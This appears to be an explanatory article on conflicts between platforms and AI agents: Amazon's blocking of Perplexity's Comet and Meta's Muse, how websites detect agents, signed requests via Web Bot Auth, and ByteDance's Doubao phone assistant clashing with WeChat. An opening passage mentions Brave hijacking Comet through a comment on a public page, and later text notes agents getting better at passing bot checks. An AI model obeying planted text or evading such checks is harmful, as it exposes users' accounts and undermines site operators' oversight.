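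Amazon's security argument is partly right. A human assistant also sees the executive's order history and home address, but doesn't send a picture of every page to another company, and a stranger can't easily take over the assistant by writing a product review. Brave's attack on Comet needed only a comment on a public page. The customer bears most of that risk and may choose to accept it, though Amazon has to deal with hijacked accounts and disputed orders. These dangers justify requiring agents to meet security standards, but not excluding an agent that does.

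The terms of use are Amazon's strongest argument. The executive has promised Amazon not to send an outside agent, and can't pass on a right they don't have. But customers can't negotiate these terms, and a website might forbid almost anything. The American Civil Liberties Union points out in *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* that a win for Amazon could affect ad blockers, translation tools and the screen readers that blind people use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the browser maker Mozilla supported Perplexity's appeal in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF has warned that a broad reading of the CFAA would let a company turn unwelcome research into a crime by sending the researcher a letter.

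Contract law therefore suits this dispute better than hacking law. A customer who breaks Amazon's terms may lose their account, but shouldn't risk prosecution. The user's consent is a good reason not to treat the agent's maker as a hacker, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to serve the agent, just as an executive's instructions wouldn't oblige a shop to admit a human assistant it had banned.

### Amazon blocks Muse

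Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent with its own technology instead of waiting for a court. It had asked Meta to take Amazon out of the product, and Meta had declined. The block began on the evening of 20 September 2026. Amazon told Muse's users in a pop-up that continued access by an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use, which its customers had agreed to.

Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse never sees the passwords. Both claims could be true, because a system can store a password without showing it to the model. Amazon can't check Meta's storage, so it has to decide whether to trust a company that did not ask for access.

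### How a website recognises an agent

A website sees only the requests that reach it and what its own code can observe in the browser. It combines several clues, none of them conclusive:

| Clue | Agent in the user's own browser | Agent on a cloud computer |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Usually that of an ordinary browser | The same, unless the maker labels it |
| Internet address | The user's home or office | Often a known data centre |
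| Cookies and device | The ones the website already knows | A new device signing in to the account |
| Clicks and typing | May be unusually fast or regular | The same |

This explains why Comet is hard to distinguish from its user, while Muse is probably easier to detect. Websites can also set a puzzle or ask for another login code when they suspect a program, but people find these checks annoying and agents are getting better at passing them. Websites can also mistake human customers for programs. Someone who works through a company network may appear to come from a data centre, and someone who uses a keyboard instead of a mouse because of a disability may appear automated.

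A website that blocks agents by such clues also encourages their makers to imitate people more closely. Signed identification avoids this contest for agents willing to identify themselves. One method, Web Bot Auth, builds on an internet standard for signing web requests and works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's maker creates a secret key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
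2. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the name of the website it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The website gets the public key from the maker's address and checks the signature.
4. The website applies its own policy. It may let the agent search for products, for instance, but not place orders.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, signed its requests this way. Signing is easier for an agent that runs in the cloud, on a computer its maker controls. If Perplexity put a secret key in every copy of Comet, someone would soon extract it, so Perplexity's servers would have to sign the requests or issue keys that expire quickly.

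A signature proves only which company runs the agent. Payment mandates such as AP2's are meant to prove that the user asked for the purchase. Websites also can't use signatures to identify an agent that doesn't sign, so those that want agents to sign will have to offer something in return.

### What a service can offer instead of its screen

A connector is the most useful thing a service can offer. With one, a shop could provide separate tools for searching, filling a basket and placing an order, and users could permit the first two without the third. The shop could also ask the customer to confirm the total on its own page, limit how often an agent sends requests, or withdraw one agent's access without locking the customer out.

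The user gives up some freedom in exchange, because the shop decides what the connector offers. It could leave out customer reviews or put sponsored products first. It could also charge agent makers for access or refuse it to competitors. Screen control is clumsy, but it lets people use tools the shop didn't choose.

### The Doubao phone

ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant went further than Comet because it could operate nearly every app on the device. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released it on 1 December 2025 as a technical preview on the Nubia M153, a phone sold in small numbers for 3,499 yuan (about $500). Users could ask Doubao to compare a product's price in several shopping apps, and it would open each app and tap through it.

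Doubao did this with an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program send taps and keystrokes to other apps. Android reserves the permission for software that the phone's maker has approved with its own signature, so ordinary app-store apps can't get it. ByteDance needed cooperation from ZTE but not from the apps' developers.

Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out or blocked them from logging in. Others had similar trouble with Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay and with some banking apps. Tencent said that it had taken no special measures and that WeChat's existing security checks were probably responsible. That is plausible, since taps generated by software are also a sign of fraud.

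ByteDance switched off Doubao's control of WeChat on 3 December. Two days later it announced restrictions on the assistant's use of financial apps and some games, and on its collection of rewards that apps offer active users. An agent that plays all night or collects every voucher spoils the game or the promotion for other people. ByteDance said the assistant already handed control back to the user for payments.

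Blocking the login was a crude defence because it shut the user out of WeChat, even for messages they wanted to write themselves. But an app has little control over software built into the phone's operating system. A milder solution would require the operating system to notify apps when an agent is acting, so that an app could refuse a payment by the agent and still let the user chat.

In 2025 a standards association in Guangdong province had already published rules that favored the apps. The rules call for permission from both the user and the other app, and reject the use of accessibility functions to control apps without that permission. Such standards are voluntary in China, so they did not settle the dispute. China's law against unfair competition could support either side. The apps could argue that ByteDance violated the law's ban on disrupting another company's online service by technical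 means. The law also forbids companies to maliciously make their own service incompatible with a lawful product, and ByteDance could argue that the apps did this.

### When the platform has its own agent

Tencent and Alibaba compete with ByteDance in AI, and Amazon competes with Perplexity and Meta in shopping assistants. In January 2026 Alibaba let its own assistant, Qwen, order through Taobao and pay through Alipay. Amazon offers Alexa for Shopping, and its Buy for Me feature buys from other companies' websites. An agent that compares shops could send customers elsewhere, costing Amazon sales and advertising revenue, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). The immediate loss from blocking agents is small, because people still use them mostly for research.

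A selfish motive for refusing an agent doesn't make a company's security concerns false. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April 2026 that shopping agents often got prices and other details wrong, and that Amazon was talking to their makers about improvements. American competition law rarely forces even a very large company to deal with a competitor.

A fair test of a platform's rules for outside agents is whether it accepts the same rules for its own. Amazon says Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. That meets Amazon's demand for openness. But an opt-out lets Amazon's agent buy from a shop until the shop objects. When another company's agent wants to buy from Amazon, Amazon cites the example of delivery apps, which get agreement first. Published conditions that any agent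 maker could meet, such as signed requests and customer confirmation of each order, would make it easier to tell a security rule from a ban on competitors.
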